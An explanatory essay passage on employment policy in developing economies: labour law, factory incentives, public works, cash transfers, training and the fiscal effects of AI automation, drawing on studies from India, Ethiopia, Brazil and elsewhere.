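India's Industrial Disputes Act of 1947 sets rules for strikes, layoffs and closures in registered factories. These rules could slow layoffs when a new technology arrives, but they could also discourage firms from hiring. Because state governments can amend the act, *Can Labor Regulation Hinder Economic Performance?* (Besley and Burgess, 2003) was able to compare states between 1958 and 1992.

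They read 113 state amendments and scored each as pro-worker (1), neutral (0) or pro-employer (−1). In 1980, for example, West Bengal removed a 45-day limit on half pay for laid-off workers, which scored 1. In 1987 Andhra Pradesh gave itself the power to ban strikes in some circumstances, which scored −1. The economists added up each state's scores over time and estimated

$$y_{st} = \alpha_s + \beta_t + \mu\,r_{s,t-1} + \xi\,x_{st} + \varepsilon_{st}$$

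Here *y* is the logarithm of an outcome, such as factory output per person, in state *s* and year *t*. The variable *r* is the running score in the previous year, and *x* stands for other conditions in the state. The *α* and *β* terms are constants for each state and year.

One more pro-worker point in Besley and Burgess's scoring of state labor law amendments lowered registered factory output per person by about 19 percent and raised output in unregistered workshops by 8.6 percent, according to *Does Labor Regulation Worsen Economic Performance?* (Okudaira 2006), a Japanese-language review of their study. Besley and Burgess also found lower formal employment and more urban poverty in states with pro-worker amendments. They suggest that giving workers more bargaining power discourages investment because owners expect workers to claim more of the returns once a factory is built.

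The index is weak evidence for such large effects. Several amendments by a state in one year counted as a single point, which left only nineteen changes in the whole period. Two of the four pro-worker states, Gujarat and Maharashtra, were among the fast-growing ones. Bhattacharjea (2006), in *Labour Market Regulation and Industrial Performance in India*, argues that Besley and Burgess miscoded some amendments, added up the scores misleadingly and reported results that are not robust. Bhattacharjea adds that they overlooked how courts interpreted the law and how weakly officials enforced it. Storm, in a later critique, objects that they looked only for harm to workers and ignored possible benefits.

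*Are all labor regulations equal?* reports that laws strengthening job security or making disputes more expensive substantially reduced registered employment and output, without raising workers' share of income. One especially contentious rule required firms with 100 or more employees to get government permission before dismissing anyone.

Large factories got around the firing rules by using contract workers, whom those rules do not protect. *Contract Labor and Establishment Growth in India* (Bertrand, Hsieh and Tsivanidis, 2025) finds that between 2000 and 2015, contract workers' share of non-managerial jobs rose from 21 to 40 percent in factories with more than 100 workers, but only from 14 to 17 percent in those with fewer than 50. Their earlier working paper, *Contract Labor and Firm Growth in India* (2021), links the rise in contract work to faster job creation at large firms and a one-time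 productivity gain of 7.6 percent across Indian manufacturing.

When the Indian state of Rajasthan relaxed its law on firing workers, total employment did not change significantly, but firms took on more contract workers and fewer permanent ones, according to Ideas for India's *The effect of easing labour restrictions* (2022). Looser firing rules seem to affect the kind of factory jobs available more than the number. If firms later automate, contract workers will be the easiest to let go.

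### Export garments in Bangladesh and Ethiopia

Bangladesh had almost no garment exports in 1980. Its clothing factories now employ about 4 million people, roughly one worker in twenty. Most of the early recruits were young women with little schooling. The industry grew partly out of a partnership with the South Korean company Daewoo, which trained about 130 Bangladeshi workers around 1980. Many of them later left to start or manage other factories.

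Bangladesh's government let exporters import cloth without paying duty and borrow against foreign orders. The duty exemption cost it little, since most of the cloth would not have been imported without the factories. Bangladesh was also lucky that, until the end of 2004, rich countries limited clothing imports from more established exporters, which pushed buyers toward new suppliers. Much of the burden fell on workers, who had low pay and worked in dangerous buildings. In 2013 the collapse of the Rana Plaza factory complex killed more than 1,100 people.

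Ethiopia tried to copy this in the 2010s. The state built industrial parks and rented factory space to foreign companies, which could pay some of the lowest wages in the clothing industry. The best-known park, at Hawassa, opened in 2016. Ethiopian clothing entered the United States duty-free under the African Growth and Opportunity Act, a trade law for eligible African countries.

In January 2022 the United States removed Ethiopia from the African Growth and Opportunity Act, which had given its clothing exports duty-free access, over human rights abuses during the war in Tigray. If a shirt leaves the factory at 5 dollars, including 50 cents in wages, a 16 percent tariff adds 80 cents, so even cutting wages to zero would not offset it. PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein and the leading investor in the Hawassa industrial park, had already announced that it would close its factory there.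 The Ethiopian government had paid for the park's roads and buildings, but the jobs there depended on US trade policy.

### What a factory job was worth in Ethiopia

Even where factories open, their jobs may be no better than the alternatives. Blattman, Dercon and Franklin (2020), in *Impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial jobs on youth*, tested this with 947 people who had applied for work at five Ethiopian companies between 2010 and 2013. The companies made drinks, shoes and clothing or grew flowers and vegetables. Four in five applicants were women, and the average applicant was 22 and had finished ninth grade.

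Each opening had about three eligible applicants, so the researchers drew lots. They offered 304 people a job, 285 a grant of about $300 with five days of business training, and 358 neither. The jobs paid $1 to $1.50 a day for 45 to 50 hours of work a week. The researchers interviewed people again after about one year and five years. The table compares the first two groups with the third.

| Difference from those offered neither | Job offer, 1 year | Grant, 1 year | Job offer, 5 years | Grant, 5 years |
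|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly earnings | no clear change | +35% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Weekly hours in factory work | +3.0 | −4.1 | no clear change | −3.5 |
| Weekly hours in own small business | no clear change | +5.4 | no clear change | no clear change |

The average person who took a factory job quit within weeks or months. People offered a factory job were more likely to report serious health problems after one year, but not after five. Only one person in six was still in factory work after five years, even among those who had been offered a job. People in all three study groups seem to have used factory jobs as a stopgap until they found less rigid and risky work.

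The grants raised earnings by about 12 birr a week in the first year, at 2010 prices, or roughly 46 dollars a year. The program cost about 450 dollars per person, including the grant. The gain did not last, as recipients gradually closed their businesses. Had it lasted all five years, it would have added up to about half the cost.

The trial measured the benefit of an early job offer, not the effect of opening a factory. The companies could hire people from the comparison group soon after the lottery, and those people averaged 7.5 hours of factory work a week after one year. New factories might help people in all three groups, much as the hiring in Odisha helped the men who stayed behind, but that benefit would not show up in a comparison between the groups.

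Blattman and colleagues also mention a more recent experiment in Ethiopia, with other firms and applicants, in which factory jobs raised employment and earnings in the short run. Still, their own result challenges models in which people queue for formal jobs because those jobs pay more. Their applicants also queued, but many knew little about the work and learned the wage only when the company hired them.

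### Wage subsidies and payroll tax cuts

Instead of building factories, a government can pay existing firms to hire. The main problem is that firms also collect the money for people they would have employed anyway. Suppose firms employ 100,000 young workers and the government offers $1,000 a year for each one. If the subsidy leads them to hire another 10,000, it costs $110 million a year, or $11,000 for each additional job.

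South Africa's Employment Tax Incentive, introduced in 2014, subsidizes jobs for low-paid workers under 30 by lowering the tax bill of companies that hire them. The economists Vimal Ranchhod and Arden Finn compared young people with those just too old to qualify and found no measurable effect on youth employment in the program's early period.

An earlier South African trial had a better result. James Levinsohn and colleagues gave randomly chosen young people vouchers that an employer could exchange for part of the holder's wages. A year later, voucher holders were about 7 percentage points more likely to have a wage job, and they were still more likely to have one after the vouchers expired. Few employers claimed the money, so the vouchers may have worked by encouraging holders to look for jobs or accept them. If holders took jobs that other young people would have gotten, total employment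 may not have risen.

Brazil cut the cost of existing jobs as well as new ones. From late 2011 it replaced employers' 20 percent payroll contribution to social security with a small tax on revenue, first in a few industries such as clothing, shoes, software and call centers. By 2015 the policy cost the government around 25 billion reais a year, and the finance minister, Joaquim Levy, said it had neither created nor protected jobs. Researchers at IPEA, a government institute, found no effect on employment, while others found gains in some industries.

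### India's production incentives

India now spends far more on attracting factories. Since 2020 its production-linked incentive schemes, with a budget of 1.91 trillion rupees, have paid companies in 14 industries for increasing their sales of goods made in India. The table shows results up to March 2026 from an assessment by NITI Aayog, the government's policy institute, as reported in Business Standard's *PLI schemes meet just 28% of employment target by FY26* (2026).

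| | Achieved | Target | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, trillions of rupees | 2.40 | 3.15 | 76% |
| Production, trillions of rupees | 22.66 | 35.38 | 64% |
| Direct jobs | 849,069 | 3 million | 28% |

The target of 3 million jobs is probably for the schemes' full lifetime. It cannot be for March 2026, as Business Standard describes it, because the newspaper also reports that the schemes met 86 percent of the jobs target up to March 2023, then 85, 156 and 31 percent of the next three yearly targets. The total could not be 28 percent if every period reached at least 31 percent. Since 58 percent of the schemes' lifetime had passed, according to Mondal (2026), in *PLI incentive utilisation at low 18.5%*, job creation would still be running at only about half the planned pace.

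NITI Aayog expects hiring to catch up as new factories reach full production. But nearly two thirds of the investment has gone into solar panels, pharmaceuticals and vehicles, which need a lot of equipment to make, according to figures in IANS's *PLI schemes attract Rs 2.4 lakh crore investment, create 14.15 lakh jobs* (2026). Companies in the vehicle scheme invested 443 billion rupees and created 67,820 jobs, according to IANS's *PLI-auto scheme attracts Rs 44,326 crore investment, generates nearly 68,000 jobs* (2026). That is about 6.5 million rupees per job, more than twice the average across all the schemes.

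By June 2026 India's production-linked incentive (PLI) schemes had created 881,000 direct jobs, and the government had paid out 367.5 billion rupees, according to IANS's *PLI framework emerges as one of India's most significant industrial policy interventions* (2026). That is about 417,000 rupees per direct job, compared with 637,000 in the original plan, which budgeted 1.91 trillion rupees for 3 million jobs. The 417,000 figure understates the cost, because companies receive the money only after they meet their sales targets, so some payments for existing jobs are still to come. The job count also includes people whom the companies would have hired anyway. If they make up half of the total, each additional job has cost about 834,000 rupees.

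The government also counts 575,000 indirect jobs, in three of the industries. Even with these, the total is about 0.3 percent of India's workforce.

### Raising productivity in local services

Rodrik concludes from figures like these that governments should stop relying on factories for jobs. In *Rethinking Development*, Hanson, Rodrik and Sandhu (2026) project that about two thirds of workers in developing countries outside China will be in jobs that need no college education and do not compete internationally. They want governments to raise productivity in those jobs.

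The examples in Rodrik's slides include a partnership between the Indian state of Haryana and ride-hailing companies, a scheme that shortened the supply chain for street vendors in Bogotá, and AI tools for small businesses. Hanson and colleagues also want large firms, such as retailers, mines and online platforms, to train and equip their small suppliers. They recommend trying many programs and revising them, because officials cannot know which businesses will succeed.

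The best evidence comes from another program on Rodrik's list, a business plan competition in Nigeria that gave winners about 50,000 dollars each. The economist David McKenzie measured its effect using the lottery that chose some of the winners. Winning raised the chance of having a firm with at least ten workers by more than 20 percentage points, and each additional job cost roughly 8,500 dollars. But the competition selected ambitious people who could write a convincing business plan, so a program for ordinary street vendors would probably create fewer jobs for the same money.

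The greatest difficulty is still the shortage of local customers. Unless people in the town earn more from somewhere else, improving the stalls may reduce their number.

Venkatesan (2026), a business leader on the boards of Hitachi and the software company ServiceNow, objects that Rodrik leaves out what AI could do for people working alone. *The real choice confronting developing countries* argues that a farmer or street vendor could now use AI to reach a middle-class income without joining a larger firm. The Kenyan trial of business advice gives little support for that, since the assistant did not raise average profits. A farmer who sells to a world market has a better chance than a vendor, because the farmer does not have to sell a larger harvest locally.

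### Vocational training and demand for workers

Hanson and colleagues pair their plan for local firms with changes in schools. Most young people in these countries will go straight from secondary school to work, but secondary education often does little to raise their earnings. Many governments are requiring school up to age 18 or considering it. The economists want to use the extra years for career and technical courses in fields such as health care, construction, personal services and IT support. Digital records of students and jobs would help officials match the courses to local employers.

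The plan includes demand for workers because training alone does not create vacancies. If a town has 50 openings for electricians and a college trains 100, at least 50 graduates will need other work, and some of those hired will have displaced untrained electricians. Trials of training programs only partly support this, because they usually compare trained people with untrained ones and don't count the jobs that untrained people lost.

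The choice of occupations to train for matters too. AI already answers many routine IT support questions, so a student who starts a three-year IT support course today may graduate into a shrinking field. Care work and construction are safer choices for now, but they expand only if households or governments can pay for more care and buildings.

### Delaying automation

Mark-Alexandre Doumba, Gabon's minister of digital economy and innovation, wants governments to slow the arrival of AI. In *Developing economies should not rush AI automation*, Doumba (2026) warns of "premature automation", in which AI eliminates office and service jobs before a country has other work to offer. Doumba writes that about 12 million young Africans enter the labor market each year and only 3 million find formal jobs.

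Doumba proposes that governments phase in AI rather than ban it. They would first digitize their records and connect their databases, then test AI in a few sectors and assess its effect on jobs before using it widely. The minister cites automated benefit systems that excluded eligible people because the registers were incomplete. A longer version, Brookings' *Why Africa should sequence not rush into AI*, cites Brazil's payment system Pix, which has more than 160 million users, as proof that latecomers can do well.

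These examples support careful preparation more than delay. Pix shows that a government can build good digital infrastructure, but it provides no evidence on whether waiting to adopt AI saves jobs. Acemoglu (2020) suggests choosing which kind of AI to adopt instead of when to adopt it, and argues that poor countries have no use for tools that automate routine work but could benefit from AI that improves schools and health care or advises farmers.

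The most serious objection to delaying AI adoption, raised by the World Bank, is that developing countries compete with each other as well as with rich ones, so late adopters may lose export work and the good jobs that come with it. A government can keep chatbots out of its own tax office, but it cannot stop foreign clients from automating. If a call center in Accra has to wait to adopt AI and its rival in Manila does not, the Accra center could lose the contract.

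Delaying automation is more practical where customers cannot go elsewhere, as in public offices and some domestic banks, but it still costs money. Suppose a bank employs 1,000 clerks at 6,000 dollars a year each, and software could do the work of 500 of them for 1,000 dollars a year per job. Postponing the software would keep 500 people in formal jobs at a cost of 2.5 million dollars a year, or 5,000 dollars per job. Nigeria's competition created new jobs at 8,500 dollars each, though a dismissed clerk might not get one of them.

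## Public works, cash transfers and training

A government that cannot attract employers or hold back automation can still hire people who lose work, send them money or train them for another job. Each of these policies also affects people who never enroll, because they look for work in the same places and sell to the same customers as those who do.

### India's rural job guarantee

Public works programs pay poor people to do manual work on local projects such as roads and drains. India ran the best-known one under a 2005 law that promised every rural household 100 days of work a year. Sukhtankar, an economist who reviewed the early research, called the word "Guarantee" in the scheme's name a misnomer because officials rationed the work.

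*General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2023) measures the effects of improving how India's rural employment guarantee scheme was run. The state of Andhra Pradesh began paying workers through biometric cards, and a lottery decided which sub-districts switched first. In those sub-districts, the earnings of beneficiary households rose by 14 percent and poverty fell by 26 percent. Work outside the scheme accounted for 86 percent of the extra income, mainly because private wages and employment both rose.

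This is surprising, since employers normally hire fewer people when wages go up. The economists' explanation is that landowners had been able to hold wages down by hiring less. Take a village where one landowner does all the hiring and a day's work on the farm is worth 300 rupees. The neediest laborer will work for 110 rupees, the next for 120 and so on, so hiring *n* people means paying each of them 100 + 10*n*. The owner's daily profit is

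$$\pi = n\,[300 - (100 + 10n)]$$

The farm's profit is highest with 10 workers at 200 rupees a day. An eleventh would produce 300 rupees but cost 310, which is 210 in pay plus a raise of 10 for each of the other ten. If public works offer anyone 240 rupees a day, nobody will work on the farm for less, so the owner can no longer keep wages down by hiring fewer people. At 240 rupees, 14 people are willing to work on the farm, and the owner gains by hiring them all.

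| | Before public works | After |
|---|---|---|
| Daily wage, rupees | 200 | 240 |
| Farm workers | 10 | 14 |
| Laborers' total pay, rupees | 2,000 | 3,360 |
| Landowner's profit, rupees | 1,000 | 840 |

Muralidharan and colleagues found several signs of this. Laborers held out for higher pay, the returns to owning land fell, and employment grew more in villages where a few people owned most of the land. The number of non-farm businesses also grew, probably because laborers had more to spend. The effect has a limit, since in the example the farm would stop hiring if public works paid more than 300 rupees.

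In Odisha, hiring away a quarter of the male casual workers for two to four weeks did not raise wages in lean months. A job guarantee, unlike such short-term hiring, gives people an alternative they can rely on when they bargain over wages. It is also possible that wages respond mostly in busier months, as they did in Odisha.

The trial measured the effect of running an existing scheme better, so it does not show what starting one would do. Landowners paid for part of the gains. In the older review, Sukhtankar also reported worse schooling for older children and considered the effect on rural productivity an open question.

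### The law that replaced it

India's parliament replaced the 2005 law in December 2025, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. The new scheme, VB-G RAM G, began on July 1, 2026 and promises 125 days of work. The old limit of 100 days had rarely mattered. Households that got work averaged 38 to 52 days a year from 2008 on, and 43 in the year to March 2026, the lowest in a decade, according to The Pioneer's *Average MGNREGS workdays fell to 43 in FY26, lowest in decade* (2026).

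A household that worked 43 days at the new scheme's average wage of 283 rupees a day would earn about 12,200 rupees in a year, and one that worked the full 125 days would earn about 35,400. The wage comes from a government factsheet summarized in IANS's *Workers listed under VB-G RAM G job scheme touch 10.88 crore* (2026). It is below the 300-rupee floor described in The News Minute's *What changes as VB-G RAM G replaces MGNREGA*, so some states may not be paying the floor.

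The change in funding probably matters more than the extra 25 days. Under the old law, the budget followed demand. The new law gives each state an allocation, according to People's Archive of Rural India's *Viksit Bharat-Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)*, and most states have to pay 40 percent of the cost of work within it. PRS Legislative Research, an Indian research institute, calculated that this would have raised the states' bill more than sixfold in 2025–26, as Hindustan Times (2026) reported. Assuming the same total cost, the states were paying less than 7 percent of it under the old law. Every state now also pays the whole cost of any work beyond its allocation. Poor states, where many people want the work, are the least able to pay.

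The allocations also make the scheme less useful against sudden job losses. When layoffs send people back to their villages, a budget that follows demand grows automatically. In 2020–21, during the pandemic, the average rose to 52 days, its highest level. A fixed allocation grows only if officials increase it.

Work fell by half in the new scheme's first month. Outlook India's *India's Rural Jobs Plunge Under New Scheme* (2026) gives the official figures.

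| | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of work, millions | 153.3 | 76.7 | −50% |
| Households with work, millions | 14.2 | 6.9 | −51% |

Households that got work had about 11 days in both months, so nearly all of the fall came from fewer households getting work. The government says it offered work to more than 98 percent of the households that asked, but that figure leaves out households whose requests officials never recorded. Two government sources blamed the fall on a pause in work during the sowing season, delays in the changeover and lower migration of laborers from states such as Bihar and West Bengal, according to the business news site Moneycontrol (2026).

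Some of the fall was probably temporary. The scheme had provided 317 million days of work by September 24. If that count starts on July 1, the scheme provided about 2.5 million days of work per calendar day in July and 4.4 million afterwards. But the sowing pause will recur every year, and it removes laborers' alternative to farm work when landowners need them most. If the explanation for the Andhra Pradesh results is right, the pause could also lower private wages, and laborers could lose more than the pay for the missing days.

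The central government has allocated 957 billion rupees to the scheme for the nine months to March 2027. The Pioneer puts the total, including the states' share, above 1.51 trillion rupees. That is almost 80 percent of the multi-year budget for India's factory production incentives.

### Public works in Addis Ababa

Ethiopia brought public works to its cities in 2017. In the capital, a public lottery chose 35 of 90 poorer neighborhoods to start in the first year, and the other 55 joined in the second. For *Urban Public Works in Spatial Equilibrium* (2023), Franklin, Imbert and colleagues surveyed 6,096 poor households before the program started and again a year later.

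The city offered each selected household up to 240 days of work a year, cleaning streets, clearing drains, collecting garbage and planting trees. A day lasted four to five hours and paid 60 birr, about 2 dollars. Private employers paid these households 46.5 birr for a day that was typically about twice as long. Fewer than 3 percent of households turned the offer down. The average household earned about 33 dollars a month, or nearly 400 dollars a year. The city also paid for tools and administration.

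The program did not increase total hours worked. In the first neighborhoods to get it, public work rose by 4.6 percentage points, measured against a 48-hour week for every adult, and private work fell by 4.7 points, or 12.8 percent. Participating households earned more because the public work paid better.

With fewer people available, private employers had to pay more. More than half of the workers commuted to other neighborhoods, so wages also rose in places that did not yet have the program. Franklin and colleagues estimate from commuting records that wages rose by 14 percent in the first neighborhoods and 3 percent in the others, and would rise by 18.6 percent everywhere once the whole city had joined. Comparing neighborhoods with and without the program would have put the increase at 9.3 percent, half the full effect.

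| Gain for the city's poor with the program everywhere | Percent |
|---|---|
| Income from taking part | 3.7 |
| Higher private wages | 16.2 |
| Better drains and cleaner streets | 2.5 |
| Total | 22.4 |

According to their model, a cash payment equal to the public wages would have helped participants more, because they could have kept their private work. Public works did better overall because they raised private wages and made streets cleaner. But nearly three quarters of the total gain comes from the wage increase, which private employers paid, and the calculation leaves out better-off households, who employ some of these workers and pay taxes for the program.

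The result might be different after mass layoffs. Few people in the survey were looking for work when the program began, so most of those it hired gave up some other activity. If many people had just lost their jobs, the program would take fewer workers from private employers, so wages would rise less and total employment would rise more.

A dismissed clerk also seems unlikely to join. The participants were mostly women, two thirds were over 35, and people with little or no schooling were the most likely to take part. Street sweeping for 33 dollars a month can support a poor family, but it replaces little of an office salary.

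### Cash transfers and formal jobs in Brazil

Brazil's Bolsa Família, created in 2004, pays poor families every month, with extra money for children who attend school and health checks. By 2012 it reached about a quarter of the population at a cost of 0.6 percent of GDP. Critics argue that it discourages formal employment, because the government can easily verify formal earnings and a family that earns too much loses the benefit.

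*Cash Transfers and the Local Economy* (Gerard, Naritomi and Silva, 2025) studies a 2009 expansion that added nearly two million families, an increase of 17 percent. The government changed its formula for dividing places among municipalities in the same year, so some gained many more places than they would have under the old formula. The paper compares these municipalities with the rest, before and after the expansion.

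Private formal employment rose by 2 to 3 percent in the municipalities that gained more benefit places. About two thirds of the increase came from workers who never received the benefit during the study, and the new jobs were mostly in businesses that sell locally. The families had more to spend, and the shops that served them hired more workers. Pay did not change for comparable workers. Idle capacity like that in Kenya's rural shops would help explain why the extra spending mostly raised employment rather than pay.

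In Brazil, each additional formal job was associated with 9,799 dollars a year in benefits, or 3.7 times the yearly minimum wage. Nigeria's business plan competition cost less, at about 8,500 dollars per job in a single payment, but the Brazilian benefits also supported poor families.

Gerard and colleagues estimate that each real in benefits raised local output by 1.46 to 1.95 reais, a figure economists call the multiplier. A simple sum shows where such a number can come from. If people spend a share *c* of every extra real on local goods and services, the sellers earn *c* and spend *c*² locally in turn, and so on. The total is

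$$c + c^2 + c^3 + \dots = \frac{c}{1-c}$$

The Brazilian estimates fit values of *c* between about 0.59 and 0.66. In a town where people mostly buy goods from elsewhere and *c* is 0.3, each real of benefits would add only 0.43 reais of output.

In *The Macroeconomic Effects of Cash Transfers* (2024), Mendes, Miyamoto and colleagues used state-level data and found that 100,000 reais of extra Bolsa Família payments created the equivalent of five formal jobs. Half of this gain was in informal work, which a study of formal employment records would miss.

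Both studies compare places that received more money with places that received less. Taxpayers all over Brazil paid for the benefits and had less to spend, so the national effect must be smaller than the local one. It is probably still positive, because poor families spend more of an extra real than the average taxpayer does.

The critics are partly right about incentives. About a quarter of the extra payments went to families who had changed their behavior to qualify, for instance by registering, reporting less income or working less in formal jobs. The increase in formal jobs already accounts for these responses.

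Gerard and colleagues also calculate the program's marginal value of public funds, which is what recipients would pay for it divided by its cost to the government after any change in tax revenue. This is about 0.75 without the effects on the local economy and 2.5 with them. Higher tax revenue alone more than doubles the 0.75, which seems to require that more than half of the payments came back as taxes on goods and services. With a multiplier below 2, the government would have to collect over a quarter of all the extra output through these taxes. That is a large share, so the 2.5 may be too high.

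### A larger transfer in Kenya

In rural Kenya, Egger and colleagues studied the one-time grants in Siaya that had barely raised prices. They found a larger multiplier than the Brazilian one, according to Gerard and colleagues. People who received no money also earned more. Output grew without a rise in total employment, which fits the idle time in the same county's shops and workshops.

Grants like these would raise the earnings of displaced people who had started selling informally but would not create wage jobs for them. The Brazilian transfers were much smaller than the Kenyan ones (0.8 percent of local output in the median municipality, compared with 15 percent in the villages), so the two multipliers are not directly comparable.

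Bolsa Família was also slow to respond to job losses in the years of the study. The government capped the number of places nationally and revised the cap every three years, so many families who met the income test received nothing. A clerk who lost a job just after a revision might have waited years for a place. Raising the cap automatically when formal employment falls would help laid-off workers more than a larger benefit for families already enrolled would.

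### Why training helps little when jobs are scarce

Training alone creates few vacancies, so a trial that compares trained people with untrained ones can make a program look much cheaper per job created than it is. Suppose 100 people are looking for work in a town with 20 vacancies, and a college trains 50 of them for 500 dollars each. Employers prefer trained applicants, so they hire 14 of the trained and 6 of the untrained.

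The college spent 25,000 dollars, and 20 people have jobs, the same number as without it. A trial comparing trained and untrained people would still find that training had raised the employment rate from 12 to 28 percent, apparently adding 8 jobs at about 3,100 dollars each. If employers could not have filled 2 of the vacancies without the training, the college added 2 jobs at a cost of 12,500 dollars each.

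Training is most useful where firms are growing and short of skilled workers, as in Brazil in the 2000s, when more schooling helped formal firms expand. A mill that is replacing cane cutters with harvesters needs only a few operators and mechanics, however many cutters take a course. Teaching people to run their own businesses is also limited by demand when there are few local customers. The Center for Global Development concludes that decades of small-business support and training have achieved little at scale.

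Many displaced workers, including most of the dismissed cane cutters, also lack the basic schooling needed for a technical course. According to the Center for Global Development, over half of all children in low- and middle-income countries reach the end of primary school unable to follow a simple text.

Call center agents and clerks are literate and often speak a second language, so they are easier to train. Knowing what to teach them is harder, because generative AI now does drafting, analysis and other office work that once looked safe.

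Jobs abroad are an exception to the shortage of vacancies. Rich countries with aging populations need nurses and care workers, and a person who trains for one of these jobs usually doesn't take work from someone else at home. How many people get these jobs depends heavily on the host country's rules. Japan has admitted only a few thousand nurses and care workers from the Philippines, Indonesia and Vietnam since 2008. They must pass licensing exams in Japanese, and about 7 percent of the nurse candidates have done so. Germany relaxed its language and qualification rules in 2023 and 2024 and issued around 200,000 work visas in the first year, according to the Center for Global Development, although some of these workers would have come without the reform.

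Even 200,000 visas a year are few compared with the 1.2 billion young people who will reach working age in developing countries by 2035. Migrants also send money home, which brings outside spending into the town, much as a cash transfer does.

### Paying for social insurance through general taxes

In many poor countries, pensions, health insurance and unemployment support come with a formal job, and employers pay for them through payroll contributions. A worker who loses the job also loses the coverage. The Center for Global Development wants these benefits tied to the person instead and funded by general taxes.

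Payroll contributions can also push hiring into informal work. Suppose an employer pays a worker 100 dollars a month and contributes another 30 for insurance that the worker values at 15. If they agree on an informal job at 120 dollars, the employer saves 10 and the worker gains 5, though the worker could end up worse off if someone falls ill. If general taxes paid for everyone's insurance, neither would gain from hiding the job.

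Coverage needs to reach everyone because giving free insurance only to informal workers, while formal workers keep paying contributions, gives people a reason to stay informal. Gerard and colleagues note this problem in research on subsidized health insurance. Governments also should not expect a surge in hiring. Researchers disagreed about whether employment rose at all after Brazil replaced payroll contributions with a small revenue tax in some industries.

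The main difficulty is the cost. If 2 million of a country's 10 million workers have formal jobs and each contributes 30 dollars a month, they raise 60 million dollars a month. Spread over all 10 million workers, that comes to 6 dollars each, a fifth of what formal workers have now. To give everyone the same coverage, the government would need another 240 million dollars a month.

Three powerful groups therefore tend to oppose the change. Members of public-sector unions already have better pensions and severance terms than any universal scheme is likely to offer. Private-sector employees have paid contributions for years and expect the benefits they paid for. The agencies that run social insurance depend on employer contributions. Informal workers would gain, but each would gain only a little, and few belong to an organization that could press for the change.

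A government can reduce opposition by honoring the rights people have already earned and adding a basic benefit underneath. This costs more at first because the government must pay for both the old promises and the new coverage. Some countries have still extended coverage widely. Rwanda has near-universal health insurance organized through communities, and Indonesia has expanded its contributory system without dismantling it.

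If AI displaces many clerks, the case for the change gets stronger, because more people lose coverage along with their jobs and payroll contributions shrink.

### When AI's profits are earned abroad

General taxes depend on income and spending inside the country, and AI can move both abroad. Suppose software replaces 100 clerks who each cost 6,000 dollars a year, a quarter of which went to the government as payroll and income taxes. The country taxes profits at 25 percent and imported software at 15 percent, and the software company pays profit tax in its own country. The table compares a local bank that buys the software with a foreign insurer that uses it to replace the staff of a local call center.

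| Change in yearly tax revenue, in dollars | Bank, software costs 100,000 | Bank, software costs 500,000 | Foreign insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll and income taxes | −150,000 | −150,000 | −150,000 |
| Sales tax on the software | +15,000 | +75,000 | 0 |
| Tax on the bank's extra profit | +121,000 | +6,000 | 0 |
| Total | −14,000 | −69,000 | −150,000 |

When the software is cheap, the bank keeps most of the savings and the government recovers nearly all the revenue by taxing the bank's profit. When the seller charges a high price, most of the savings leave the country, and the government depends on its sales tax. Raising that tax would recover more revenue but make AI tools more expensive for farmers and shopkeepers who might benefit from them.

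In the third case, the government has no gains to tax, because neither the insurer nor the software company operates in the country and the call center earns less. Korinek and Stiglitz's concern that no institution can compensate losers across borders applies here, because the tax base that would pay for the clerks' cash transfers is abroad.

A country that relies on call centers could lose a lot of tax revenue. The Philippine outsourcing industry's revenue equals roughly 8 percent of GDP. If the industry lost a tenth of its revenue, and the government had been collecting a fifth of the lost amount in taxes, the government would lose 0.16 percent of GDP. That is more than a quarter of the share of GDP that Brazil spent on Bolsa Família in 2012.
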